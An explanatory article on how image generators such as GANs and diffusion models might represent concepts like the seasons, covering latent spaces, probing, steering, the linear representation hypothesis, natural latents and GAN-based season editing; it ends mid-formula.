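# How image generators represent concepts such as the seasons

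## What is a latent variable, and where does an image generator keep one?

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a short written description called a prompt. Given a prompt for a street in winter, it may draw snow on the pavement, a bare tree under a grey sky or a woman in a heavy coat. These pictures have few pixels in common, yet a viewer recognises winter in each. Snow, bare branches and coats are realisations of winter, meaning visible forms that the concept takes. Researchers want to know whether these realisations share some quantity inside the network that corresponds to the season, what shape that quantity has, and how one change to it can put snow on a field and take the leaves off a street tree.

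The seasons are a good test case for this question. Each can appear in an image in many ways, and most of these also occur for other reasons. For example, a tree may be bare because it is dead, and a person may wear a coat because of rain. The seasons also follow each other in a cycle, so a straight scale with two ends may not fit them. The search for where a generator represents them starts with the latent variable, an idea from statistics. This is difficult in practice because engineers use the word "latent" for several places in a modern generator, which do different jobs.

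### An unobserved cause

A latent variable is a quantity that is not directly observed but explains why observed things vary together. *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2025) similarly describes a latent variable model as one that assumes unobserved variables behind the data. In a collection of undated outdoor photographs, for example, snow and bare trees appear together more often than chance would predict. Neither causes the other, and the season explains why they appear together.

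In an invented set of photographs, half were taken in winter and half in summer. Snow appears in 60% of the winter photographs and none of the summer ones, and bare trees appear in 90% of the winter photographs and 5% of the summer ones. Within each season, snow and bare trees are independent, so someone who already knows the season learns nothing more about the trees from the snow. Across the whole set, snow appears in 30% of the photographs and bare trees in 47.5%. If the two were independent across the set, they would appear together in about 14% of the photographs. They appear together in 27%, and the season accounts for the entire difference.

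The general formula is

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Here x is a picture and z is the latent variable. p(z) is how common each value of z is, and p(x|z) is how probable the picture is given that value. The integral adds up the contributions of all values of z to give p(x), which *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) calls a "mixture of distributions". If z is the season, the integral becomes a sum of four terms, one of which is p(x|winter) p(winter). Such a model generates a picture by first drawing a season and then drawing a picture from that season's distribution. Pictures drawn for winter can still differ greatly, because p(x|winter) covers the field, the street and the coat.

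In a neural generator, z is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the latent space is the set of all values the list can take. Nobody labels one of the numbers "season" before training. Encoding the season helps the network produce snow and bare trees in the right combinations, but the network may encode it in one number, in a combination of many, or in no single place. "Season variable" here means whatever internal quantity represents the season, if there is one.

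For a neural network, the integral is far too large to compute. Each family of generators handles this problem differently, and the method determines where a season variable could be.

### Generative adversarial networks: one vector in, one picture out

The generative adversarial network (GAN), which dates from 2014, never computes the integral. It consists of two networks that engineers train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The discriminator D receives a picture and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey of the field, give the training objective as

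min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E means an average, over real pictures x in the first term and over random vectors z in the second. Training the discriminator pushes the sum up and training the generator pushes it down. The contest balances when generated pictures have the same distribution as real ones. After training, the discriminator has no further use.

The generator then produces the picture in a single pass. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how this works in StyleGAN, the GAN behind much of the research on editable properties. A first network of 8 layers converts z into a second vector, w. A second network of 18 layers builds the picture, with two layers for each resolution from 4 × 4 up to 1024 × 1024 pixels. At every layer, w sets the strength of the visual features, and separate noise inputs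 supply small random details. Apart from those details, w alone determines the picture. Xia, Zhang and colleagues note in *GAN Inversion* (2021) that vectors close together give pictures that look alike.

GANs have since fallen behind at following prompts, but Wu and colleagues still recommend them where speed and fine control over the latent vector matter more.

### Diffusion: many small steps from noise

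Most text-to-image generators now start from noise and remove it gradually. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this practical by running the process on a compressed version of the image. The compression comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks of which one, the encoder, shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers and the other, the decoder, restores it. *What the DAAM* (2022) outlines the procedure for Stable Diffusion, the best-known early system:

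1. A text encoder, which is a language model trained beforehand, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word.
2. A random number generator fills a grid with noise. The seed, a single number that the user can choose, fixes this noise.
3. The denoising network takes the noisy grid, the current noise level and the text vectors, and predicts how the grid should change. The program applies a small part of that change and repeats the step.
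4. The VAE decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

Many recent models use a version of step 3 that goes by the name of flow matching. Engineers mix a compressed training image with noise in the proportion x_t = (1 − t) · image + t · noise, and train the network to predict the difference, noise minus image. Generation runs from t = 1, pure noise, to t = 0. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) writes the step for the FLUX family of models as

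x_{t−Δt} = x_t − Δt · v(x_t, t, c)

where v is the prediction and c the encoded prompt. Suppose one number in the grid starts at 1.0 and has the value 0.2 in the finished image. A perfect prediction is v = 0.8, and ten steps with Δt = 0.1 subtract 0.08 each. At the start, however, many finished images are still possible, and the best available prediction is an average over them. For the prompt "a park" that average includes summer parks and winter parks. As the picture takes form, the range of possible outcomes narrows and the predictions become specific.

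The prompt influences the image through attention, which lets one part of a network draw information from another. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that in Stable Diffusion, each location in the image draws on the parts of the prompt relevant to it. The patch that will become a tree can draw on the word "winter" separately from the patch that will become the road. Newer models put the text vectors and the image patches into one sequence, in which each can draw on all the others.

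### Generators in use in 2026

Wu and colleagues compared ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026 and found that almost none of the leading systems still used the U-Net, the hourglass-shaped denoising network of Stable Diffusion. Most instead use a multimodal diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks that process text and image together, and are trained with flow matching.

Qwen-Image-2.0, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is typical. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL encodes the prompt. The VAE shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers per position, which reduces a 1024 × 1024 pixel image from 3.1 million colour values to about 262,000 numbers. The full model takes 40 denoising steps and a faster version takes 4. FLUX.2 klein is smaller but has the same three parts. *ImageTTS* (2026)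 lists them as a Qwen3 text encoder, a VAE that shrinks each side by a factor of 8, and a transformer with 3.9 billion parameters. A few systems leave out the compression. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) cites one of them, HiDream-O1-Image, whose transformer works on pixels.

In Qwen-Image-2.0, a language model with 9 billion parameters rewrites the prompt and adds details of lighting, material and layout before the image model receives it. This matters for any study of seasons because, if a user types "a street in winter" and the rewritten prompt mentions fresh snow, the choice to show winter with snow happened in text, before denoising began.

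A different family of generators produces an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. A tokenizer, a network that splits the image into patches, replaces each patch with an entry from a fixed codebook, and a transformer predicts the entries one after another:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

These autoregressive models, such as LongCat-Next, have no starting noise. They introduce randomness each time they sample a token, and an early token that shows snow makes later snow more likely. Wan-Image combines the two approaches by using an autoregressive model to produce a plan and a flow-matching model to generate the image from it. Wu and colleagues describe such hybrids with the formula p(x|c) = ∫ p(z|c) p(x|z, c) dz, which is the latent variable formula with a prompt c added and the plan as z.

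The architecture of the best-known commercial systems is uncertain. *LogicVal* (2026) classes OpenAI's GPT Image as autoregressive and leaves Google's Gemini unclassified. Wu and colleagues note that both companies publish almost nothing about how their image systems work, and guess that the part of GPT-Image-2 that draws the picture is a diffusion model. Nobody outside the companies can look for a season variable in these systems, so the evidence comes from models with public weights.

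### Four candidates for the latent space of a diffusion model

The latent space is easy to locate in a GAN. It is harder to locate in a diffusion model because engineers use "latent" for four different things: the starting noise, the text embedding (the list of vectors from the text encoder), the VAE's compressed image, and the activations (the numbers the network computes at each block).

Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, names four properties that people expect of a latent space, mostly from experience with GANs. Density means every point gives a sensible picture. Smoothness means small moves give small changes. Organisation means the closer two points are, the more alike their pictures look, and points between them give mixtures. Relevance means a change in the space changes the picture noticeably. Schaerf tested the candidates by adding either noise or the value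 for "a dog" to each, and judged them as follows.

| Space | Density | Smoothness | Organisation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector of a GAN | yes | yes | yes | determines nearly the whole picture |
| Starting noise | yes | partly | no | composition only |
| Text embedding | largely | largely | not in visual terms | strong |
| Compressed image of the VAE | no | no | no | arbitrary |

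Other work attributes more influence to the starting noise. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often share pose, colour gradients and layout. *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a finding that certain patches of noise tend to turn into specific content. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some noises lead to a picture that matches the prompt even when the prompt has little weight, while others drift away from the prompt even when it has a lot. The seed therefore affects more than the layout, but none of these findings suggests that the noise has an orderly place for "winter".

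The word "winter" enters the image generator through the text embedding. This embedding comes from the text encoder, and its geometry need not match how the pictures look. When Schaerf took the midpoint between the embeddings of a dog and of an astronomer riding a horse, the model drew the interior of a room. Similarly, the midpoint between "summer" and "winter" might produce autumn, but it might produce something else.

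The VAE's compressed image determines everything in the final picture, because the decoder has nothing else to work from, so "arbitrary" is an odd word for its relevance. Schaerf's comparison with a JPEG file is more helpful, since the grid is a compact copy of the finished picture and doesn't show how the model composed it. *SDXL* (2023), the report on a later version of Stable Diffusion, supports this reading. It reports that the diffusion network composes most of the meaningful content, while a better autoencoder improves fine local detail. Newer VAEs have more ordered compressed spaces than older ones. The Qwen team trained theirs to agree with a semantic representation of images, and *When Local Rules Create Global Order* argues that good generation needs a compressed space that is smooth locally and well spread out overall. Colours, at least, are arranged regularly in one such space.

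That leaves the activations. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has 38 blocks, so a run of 40 steps produces 1,520 sets of activations. Each set is a grid of vectors, and each vector mostly concerns the part of the picture at the same position. One layer of Stable Diffusion 2 has 1280 × 16 × 16 numbers, about 328,000, compared with 512 in the latent vector of a typical GAN. In a U-Net, skip connections link early layers directly to late ones, so information can bypass the narrow middle layer, called the bottleneck, and no single layer has to hold the whole picture.

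### What happens when one layer is swapped

To find out what each layer does, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, generated two images side by side in Stable Diffusion 2. At every denoising step, they replaced the first image's activations at one layer with the second's and let the rest of the network run as usual. They repeated this for each layer. If the first image takes on the layout or colours of the second, the layer carries whichever of these changed.

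The fourth and fifth skip connections carried the spatial structure. The bottleneck had almost no effect, although someone used to GANs would expect it to be the latent space. Knowing this, the researchers could turn a painted bird into a sparrow or an eagle and keep the scene around it.

Schaerf extended the comparison to other models and found a similar division in almost all of them. One or more layers set the structure of the image, others its content, and others its surface, meaning colours and fine detail. The positions of these layers vary considerably between models. The content layers come before the surface layers in most models, but after them in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The most important layers are in the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL, and in the second half of the network in Kandinsky. Schaerf also reports the division in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which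 have no bottleneck and are more similar to current generators. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) is consistent with this, since removing layers, swapping activations and adding vectors in Flux all showed that layer 18 has an unusually large effect. A researcher who finds the season at one block of a model has therefore learned little about which block to try in another.

The three categories come from looking at the resulting pictures, and they are not sharply defined. A season also involves all three. Low golden light is surface, snow and coats are content, and the outline of a leafless tree is partly structure. A season variable could be spread over several layers, or it could sit in one layer and influence the others. Swapping cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a swap transfers everything the layer encodes at once.

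A diffusion model might also have a latent variable without storing it in a single place. Franzese, Martini and colleagues (2024) develop a theory of this kind in *Latent Abstractions in Generative Diffusion Models*. They treat the gradually clearing image as a series of noisy measurements of something unobserved, the "latent abstraction", and the network as a device that updates a probability distribution over it at each step. In the case of the park, summer and winter would both have substantial probability at the start, and the distribution would later settle on one of them. The mathematics also implies that a property with only local effects cannot influence the image until the properties with global effects are settled, which agrees with many observations that the broad meaning of a picture appears before its details. Season affects light, ground and plants, so it should settle early.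 The theory does not specify which numbers in the network hold the distribution.

### Directions, probes, steering and seeds

Researchers need tools to search so many numbers, and a toy network whose activation has only two numbers is enough to show how these work. Suppose it produces four pictures with these activations:

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Field | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Street | (3, 0) | (4, 2) |

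The step from summer to winter is (1, 2) in both rows, and the step from field to street is (2, −1) in both columns. A fixed vector like these, along which one property of the image is supposed to change, is called a direction. The two directions are at right angles, so a researcher can change the season in this network without changing the place. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that real networks store concepts along straight directions like these.

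A probe is a small model that predicts a property from activations. Here it can be a weighted sum, the first number plus twice the second. Both summer pictures score 3 and both winter pictures score 8, so a threshold of 5.5 separates them.

Steering means changing an activation during generation to change the output, usually by adding a vector. Adding (1, 2) to the summer street gives (4, 2), the winter street. Adding the same vector to the summer field gives (2, 3), the winter field. The same change produces two different pictures because the starting activations differ. Adding half the vector to the summer street gives (3.5, 1), which matches none of the four pictures. The network might draw a dusting of snow, an autumn street, or something unusable. In a GAN, the same operation acts on the latent vector, and Xia and colleagues illustrate it with one vector for age and another for smiling.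 In Flux, *One-Step is Enough* adds a scaled vector to the output of every layer from the 18th onward.

The choice of examples can spoil both steering and probing. Suppose a researcher has only pictures of summer streets and winter fields. The step between them is (2, 3) − (3, 0) = (−1, 3). Adding this step to the summer street changes the season to winter but also turns the street into a field. This is entanglement, where changing one property also changes another. A probe with the weights −1 and 3 separates the researcher's own pictures well, scoring −3 for the summer street and 7 for the winter field. But it gives both the summer field and the winter street a score of 2, halfway between those scores, so it cannot tell them apart. Even when a probe reads the season correctly, later layers may not use the numbers it reads. Steering tests directly whether they do.

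To make the comparison fair, a researcher generates the picture twice from the same seed, once with the added vector and once without. If the seeds differed, a change in the light or the trees could come from the noise alone.

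## What would count as a generator having a concept of season?

A probe that separates winter pictures from summer pictures has detected a difference inside the network, but whether that difference counts as a concept of season depends on what we mean by a concept. The word "winter" in the prompt, the visible signs of winter in the picture, and a variable inside the generator that links those signs are three different things.

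### Word, sign and variable

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, keep these apart by describing where training data come from. First there is an image y. A person looks at it, forms a mental summary c of everything that matters for a caption, and writes the caption x from that summary. A text-to-image generator has to go the other way, from caption to image:

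p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|c) p(c|x) dc

The prompt determines how probable each summary c is, and the summary determines how probable each picture is. A concept variable is any quantity that depends only on c. Whether the picture shows a man is a concept variable, but whether pixel 14 is red is not, because no caption depends on it.

On this account, a prompt gives a probability distribution over seasons. "A street in winter" puts nearly all the probability on winter, while "a street" spreads it over all four seasons. "Children building a snowman" suggests winter without using the word, and "a winter coat on a hanger" uses the word but leaves the season of the scene open. The word "winter" is therefore only evidence about the scene's season, as is each visible sign.

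A generator could draw convincing winter streets without a season variable. Suppose training had linked the word "winter" to snow and, separately, to bare trees, but had not linked snow to bare trees. When asked for "a snowy street", the generator would draw leafy trees about as often as for "a street". In a generator with a season variable, the word "snowy" would shift that variable towards winter, and the trees would have bare branches. That result would not show where the variable is, because the text encoder is itself a language model and may link snow to winter before the image network starts.

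### Five possible shapes

If the activations do contain a season variable, it could have any of these forms:

| Form | How the activations encode the season | How autumn becomes winter |
|---|---|---|
| Region, or cluster | pictures of one season lie close together | any move that ends in the winter region |
| Direction | by the amount of one fixed vector | add more of that vector |
| Subspace | by a position in a plane or a space of a few dimensions | add a vector specific to this pair of seasons |
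| Ordered curve | by a position along a bent line with two ends | a step along the line, in a direction that depends on the starting point |
| Loop | by a position on a closed curve | a step along the loop, which eventually leads back to autumn |

The forms overlap. A loop lies inside some subspace, and regions can sit along a line or around a ring. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) notes that a direction is a straight curve, and also reports measurements of bent curves in the generator FLUX.1.

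Wang and colleagues prove that the subspace for a concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so four seasons need no more than three. Their proof concerns the score, which a diffusion network learns to estimate. The score is the change that would make a noisy picture more probable given the prompt. The proof also assumes that the generator can produce the visible features of one concept without knowing the value of the other. They give sex and species as an example where this assumption fails. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of a picture shows "male" independently of the species. When the researchers tried to edit sex separately from species in Stable Diffusion, the method failed. Season and place may well be a similar pair, since winter looks different in a field and on a tropical beach.

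### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers have paid by far the most attention to directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, compared with two in 2022. They trace the term's popularity to a 2022 sentence by Elhage and colleagues: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space."

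The sentence is false if it is about all features, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If it is about only some features, almost nothing could refute it, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, give a version precise enough to test. Write φ(z) for the activation that a picture with properties z produces. A network represents a concept linearly if, for any two of its values, such as summer and winter, there is one fixed vector v such that every pair of pictures z and z′ that differ only in this respect satisfies

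φ(z′) − φ(z) = αv

for some number α. A stricter version requires α = 1, and the toy network with two numbers per activation satisfies it. The looser version allows the step from summer to winter to be twice as long for a field as for a street.

Each pair of values has its own vector v, so the step from spring to summer may point in a different direction from the step from summer to autumn. This form of the hypothesis therefore allows the seasons to form a cycle, for example as the four corners of a square. However, the step from summer to winter must point in the same direction in every scene.

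Sonthalia and colleagues found that this often happens with other concepts. They examined 46 vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers but do not generate pictures. In nearly every case they could detect a consistent direction within one kind of picture, such as kitchens, but the direction often failed to carry over to other kinds. The direction for dry to wet carried over in only 18% of comparisons, the one for clean to dirty in 52%, and the one for ancient to modern in 82%. A generator might similarly have one winter direction for fields and another for streets. A researcher who tested only fields would find a consistent direction and could wrongly conclude that it applied to winter scenes in general.

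Lee and colleagues want anyone making a claim of this kind to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. They also separate two claims that researchers often conflate. The first is that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the feature with an error below a stated limit. The second is that the network uses this information, so that changing it changes the output to match.

The choice of which feature to probe for matters as much as the choice of layer. In one example, probes on a network trained on games of Othello distinguished black discs from white with 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. An image generator might likewise represent the difference between cold and warm clearly, but the four calendar seasons less clearly.

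The word "direction" is also ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. In the toy network, the step from summer to winter was (1, 2), and the weights of the probe were also 1 and 2. Now suppose the network doubles the first number of every activation and the next layer halves it again. The pictures stay the same. The step becomes (2, 2), but the probe now needs the weights 0.5 and 2 to give its old scores. A steering vector and a set of probe weights can therefore have the same numbers in one version of a network and different numbers in another that draws identical pictures, so finding one does not by itself give you the other.

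### Curves, loops and separate points

The definition of a representation manifold covers the remaining shapes. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) first describes the concept itself as a space Z of possible values, some closer together than others. A map φ from Z into the activation space represents the concept if it sends different values to different points. If φ is also continuous, so that nearby values go to nearby points, the set of points φ(Z) is a representation manifold. Under mild conditions it has the same topology as Z, so an interval gives a curve, a circle gives a loop and a rectangle gives a sheet, though each may bend and twist through extra dimensions.

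The expected shape therefore depends on how a season is defined. If it is a date in the year, Z is a circle and the manifold is a loop. If it is a scale from midwinter to midsummer, Z is an interval and the manifold is a curve. If it is one of four names, the result is four separate points, according to the account in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025). A researcher who finds four clusters and another who finds a ring may both be right about the concept each tested.

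The same work gives a reason why a network would bend a simple scale. The next layer mostly takes weighted sums of activations, and along a straight line a weighted sum can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same. That is enough to compute how warm a scene should look on a scale from winter to summer, but not how much blossom it should have, since blossom should peak in spring and be absent at both ends. If the line bends into a second dimension, a weighted sum can have such a peak.

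In practice the season shares its activation with everything else in the picture. Modell's model for this is superposition, in which the activation is a sum

x = φ₁(z₁) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η(ξ)

with one term for each concept and a last term for the rest of the content. A field and a street in winter would then have the same season term and different terms for the place. This is an assumption about networks, and the directions that failed to carry over in Sonthalia and colleagues' vision encoders are evidence that it does not always hold.

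### Natural latents: a test that starts from the pictures

All these definitions require someone to choose the concept's values in advance. A direction for brightness can be as straight as one for season. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead start with the observable parts of the world and ask which hidden variable accounts for what they have in common.

They imagine two observers who make the same predictions about everything they can see but explain it with different latent variables. When can the first be sure that the second's variables determine hers? For present purposes, the first observer is a person with a concept of winter, and the second is a generator whose pictures have the same statistics as real photographs. The answer is a pair of conditions on a latent variable Λ and the observable parts X₁, …, Xₙ:

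- **Mediation:** the parts are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) · … · P(Xₙ|Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the approximate version, H may be as large as some small ε.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the standard example. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine its temperature, and once the temperature is known, distant portions carry no further information about each other.

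Mediation alone is too easy to satisfy, because a network could store the whole left half of a picture, which would trivially account for everything the two halves have in common. Redundancy rules this out, because nobody can reconstruct every detail of the left half from the right half. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Λ meets both conditions, making it a natural latent, every other variable that mediates between the same parts must contain it.

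### Winter in numbers

In the invented winter and summer photographs from before, snow appears in 60% of the winter pictures and none of the summer ones, and bare trees appear in 90% of the winter pictures and, this time, 2% of the summer ones. If the two signs were independent over the whole set, they would appear together in 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.138 of the pictures, but they appear together in 0.27. Among the winter pictures alone the figure is 0.54, which is exactly 0.6 × 0.9, so the excess disappears once the season is fixed, and mediation holds exactly.

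Redundancy is a separate question. Before anyone looks at a picture, the two seasons are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. Snow identifies the picture as winter, but a picture without snow still has a 29% chance of being from winter. On average, knowing only whether there is snow leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty, and knowing only about the trees leaves 0.31 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem still applies when its conditions hold only approximately, but its guarantee is weaker. Given any other mediating variable, the remaining uncertainty about the natural latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that limit is 0 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 bits, but the latent has only 1 bit of information, so for these two signs the theorem guarantees nothing about what a generator contains.

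The bound is smaller when pictures contain more signs of the season. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a loaded die, where one roll gives little information about the bias but 500 rolls give a lot. Suppose the pictures contain six signs, independent within a season, each present in 90% of winter pictures and 2% of summer ones. If we split the signs into two groups of three, either group leaves only about 0.05 bits of uncertainty about the season, and the bound falls to about 0.1 bits. The six signs also easily meet a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the latent can still be recovered when any one sign is missing.

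Small parts often need to be grouped because they reveal nothing on their own. A single atom does not show whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, and a patch of grey sky does not show the season. The information is in the arrangement of many parts. How to define redundancy for such cases is still an open problem.

### When place or temperature links the signs

The example assumed that the season is the only link between the signs, but real photographs can have other links, such as climate. Suppose half the winter pictures come from a cold region, where snow appears in 90% of them and coats in 90%. The other half come from a mild region, where the figures are 30% and 50%. Suppose also that snow and coats are independent within each region. Across all winter pictures, snow appears in 60% and coats in 70%. If the two were independent within winter, they would appear together in 42% of the winter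 pictures. They appear together in 48% because both are more common in the cold region, so the season alone no longer explains how often they occur together.

An obvious repair is to expand the latent variable to include both season and place. This restores mediation, because the expanded variable accounts for the signs, but it makes redundancy worse, because no single sign reveals both season and place. A winter picture with snow has only a 75% chance of coming from the cold region, and a summer picture without snow gives no information about the region.

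The variable a researcher finds also depends on which signs they choose. Two cylinders of gas that push against each other have the same pressure but may differ in temperature, so the natural latent between them is the pressure alone. Snow and coats both follow the temperature, while bare branches and a low sun depend more on the time of year. A researcher who works with snow and coats may therefore find a variable for cold, which is one of the stand-ins that practical tests have to rule out. One way to avoid this is to look for a natural latent with the place held fixed.

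### From pictures to activations

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects the probability distributions discussed in *Natural Latents* to the activations a researcher would study. Suppose the season is a natural latent between the left and right halves of a set of pictures. Activations that mediate between the halves must then encode the season, possibly along with other things. Activations that can be estimated from either half alone contain no information about the picture beyond the season. Activations with both properties carry the same information as the season.

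The supposition at the start is hard to meet because the halves of an ordinary picture also share a place, a time of day and an artistic style, so the season is only one of the factors that mediate between them. To isolate the season, a researcher has to hold the other factors constant or find a way to separate them from it.

Even then, the theorem would not determine the shape of the representation. Wentworth's end-of-year post *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) acknowledges that the theory explains much about what information a system must pass on, but much less about how the system represents it. A direction, a curve and a loop could all carry the same information about the season. A reader of the post objected that the theory also groups together importantly different things, such as a particular rigid body and a general category like "tree". A similar problem arises with the seasons, since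 the winter of one photograph and the general character of winter are different variables over different sets of observations.

### An attempt to build an image editor

In late 2023 and early 2024, the two researchers who developed natural latents spent three to four months on an image editor meant to find natural latents inside an existing image generator's network and let a user change them. They hoped these variables would match human concepts better than the variables in earlier tools did, so that an edit would feel like changing something in the scene. To save time, they took the quickest and crudest option at every step.

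By their own account, the project did not work very well. They wanted edits as specific as moving one person's head, but did no better than in an earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits, where any natural-looking change had been good enough. They also learned little from the failure and came to regard the project as a major mistake. Because of the shortcuts, the result is weak evidence against the theory, but the theory still lacks a demonstration that it can find an editable concept in a modern generator. By the end of 2025 they were mainly looking for the next piece of theory.

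They still think that research on the insides of networks should concentrate on image generators instead of language models, because they want to understand the physical world, and pixels have a simpler relation to it than words do. A statistical link between the words "human" and "dog" is a fact about texts, and getting from there to people and animals takes a further, complicated step. A similar link between parts of a picture is much closer to a fact about where people and dogs are found.

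Several people who replied online were unconvinced. One argued that the subject of the training data hardly matters for the questions researchers can tackle today, such as how networks learn and combine their internal parts. Another said images are messy grids of colour values seen from one angle, whereas text already comes in units close to human concepts. The answer was that this preprocessing is what needs explaining. A third reported a common view that more techniques work on larger and more capable language models. Others doubted this view.

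The choice is less clear-cut for the seasons than either side suggests. A text-to-image generator learns what snow looks like from images, but it receives the word "winter" from a language model that has already learned from text which things go with winter.

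## What did GANs show about seasons and weather?

Before users could type "winter" into a prompt, researchers built generators that took the season as a numerical input. Later work looked for a similar variable in GANs that had learned from photographs alone, without being told the season.

### Seasons as an input

For *Transient Attributes for High-Level Understanding and Editing of Outdoor Scenes* (2014), Laffont, Ren and colleagues collected 8,571 pictures from 101 fixed webcams. Crowdworkers labelled each picture for 40 properties that change while the scene stays the same, such as "autumn", "winter", "rain" and "sunny". Because the cameras did not move, a summer picture and a winter picture from the same camera show how winter changes the look of that place.

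A change of season affects trees, ground and buildings differently, so Laffont and colleagues' program learned separate colour changes for different regions of a scene. To give a new photograph "more winter", the program found a similar webcam scene, matched its regions to those in the photograph and applied each region's colour change. It worked poorly for turning winter into summer because changing colours cannot create the texture of leaves.

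A neural generator can learn these changes itself. *Learning to Generate Images of Outdoor Scenes from Attributes and Semantic Layouts* (Karacan, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a GAN whose generator received random noise, the 40 attribute values and a layout map. The map marked each position as one of 18 things, such as sky, grass or building, or as unlabelled. The network copied the attribute values to all 128 × 128 positions, so at each position it had both the weather and the kind of surface to draw. The training set combined the webcam pictures with 9,201 other outdoor photographs. Raising the value for night darkened the sky, and raising the value for rain turned it grey.

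*Manipulating Attributes of Natural Scenes via Hallucination* (Karacan, Akata and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger version that includes the seasons, with 512 × 512 pixels and 150 kinds of region. Increasing "winter" turned grass white, and increasing "autumn" turned it brown. "Clouds" changed only the sky, while "fog" blurred distant objects. "Snow" was a separate input that also whitened the ground, so its effect overlapped with that of "winter". A second program then transferred the look of the generated scene to the user's own photograph.

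Karacan and colleagues also generated one scene 100 times with different noise. The noise mostly changed irregular textures such as sky, trees and grass, whereas the attributes changed the look of the whole picture. To check whether the generator followed the attributes it was given, they used a separate network that estimates attributes from a picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean squared error was 0.015 for generated pictures and 0.010 for real ones. This test slightly favors the generator, because the same network had produced the first draft of the labels for about half the training set.

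Because the layout map fixed which objects appeared and where, setting "winter" could turn a lawn white but could not add a coat to a passer-by. The design also doesn't show how a model would arrange the seasons relative to one another, because each attribute was a separate number. A user could set "summer" and "winter" to their maximum together, and nothing placed autumn between them.

### Summer to winter without labels for each picture

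Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, needed only two sets of photographs. They downloaded pictures of Yosemite from Flickr and sorted them by date into 1,273 from summer and 854 from winter. No summer picture had a winter counterpart taken from the same spot.

Their system, CycleGAN, trains one network G to turn summer into winter and another, F, to turn winter into summer. For each season, a discriminator compares the results with real photographs. This alone would allow G to ignore its input and return any convincing winter scene, so the training objective adds a penalty:

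E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

Here x is a summer photograph, y is a winter photograph, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences between pixels. The penalty is small only if the translated picture keeps enough of the original for the other network to restore it.

The method often succeeded at changing colour and texture, and the published examples of season transfer are among its better results. It had little success changing shapes. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, the pictures hardly changed. They suspected this was because the generator's architecture suited changes of appearance. Such a system can add snow to a meadow, but it probably can't dress a hiker in winter clothes.

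In CycleGAN, the user sets the season by choosing which network to run, and that network produces exactly one translation of each photograph. The model has no season variable that a user could turn up or down. Sorting the training photographs by date had the advantage that a snowless January picture still counted as winter.

### Looking for weather in models that had no labels

By 2019, StyleGAN could produce realistic scenes without any information about weather. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, asked which attributes such a model had learned to vary. They studied separate models for bridges, churches, towers and several kinds of room, and tested each attribute in four steps:

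1. They generated 500,000 pictures from random codes (latent vectors), and an existing classifier scored every picture for 102 scene attributes.
2. For one attribute, such as "sunny", they kept the 2,000 codes with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest.
3. They fitted a linear support vector machine, a probe that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary. The vector n, of length 1, points straight across this boundary.
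4. They generated 1,000 new pictures, moved each code by 2n, generated the pictures again and compared the classifier's scores.

The final score for an attribute is

Δs = (1/K) Σ max(F(G(z_k + λn)) − F(G(z_k)), 0)

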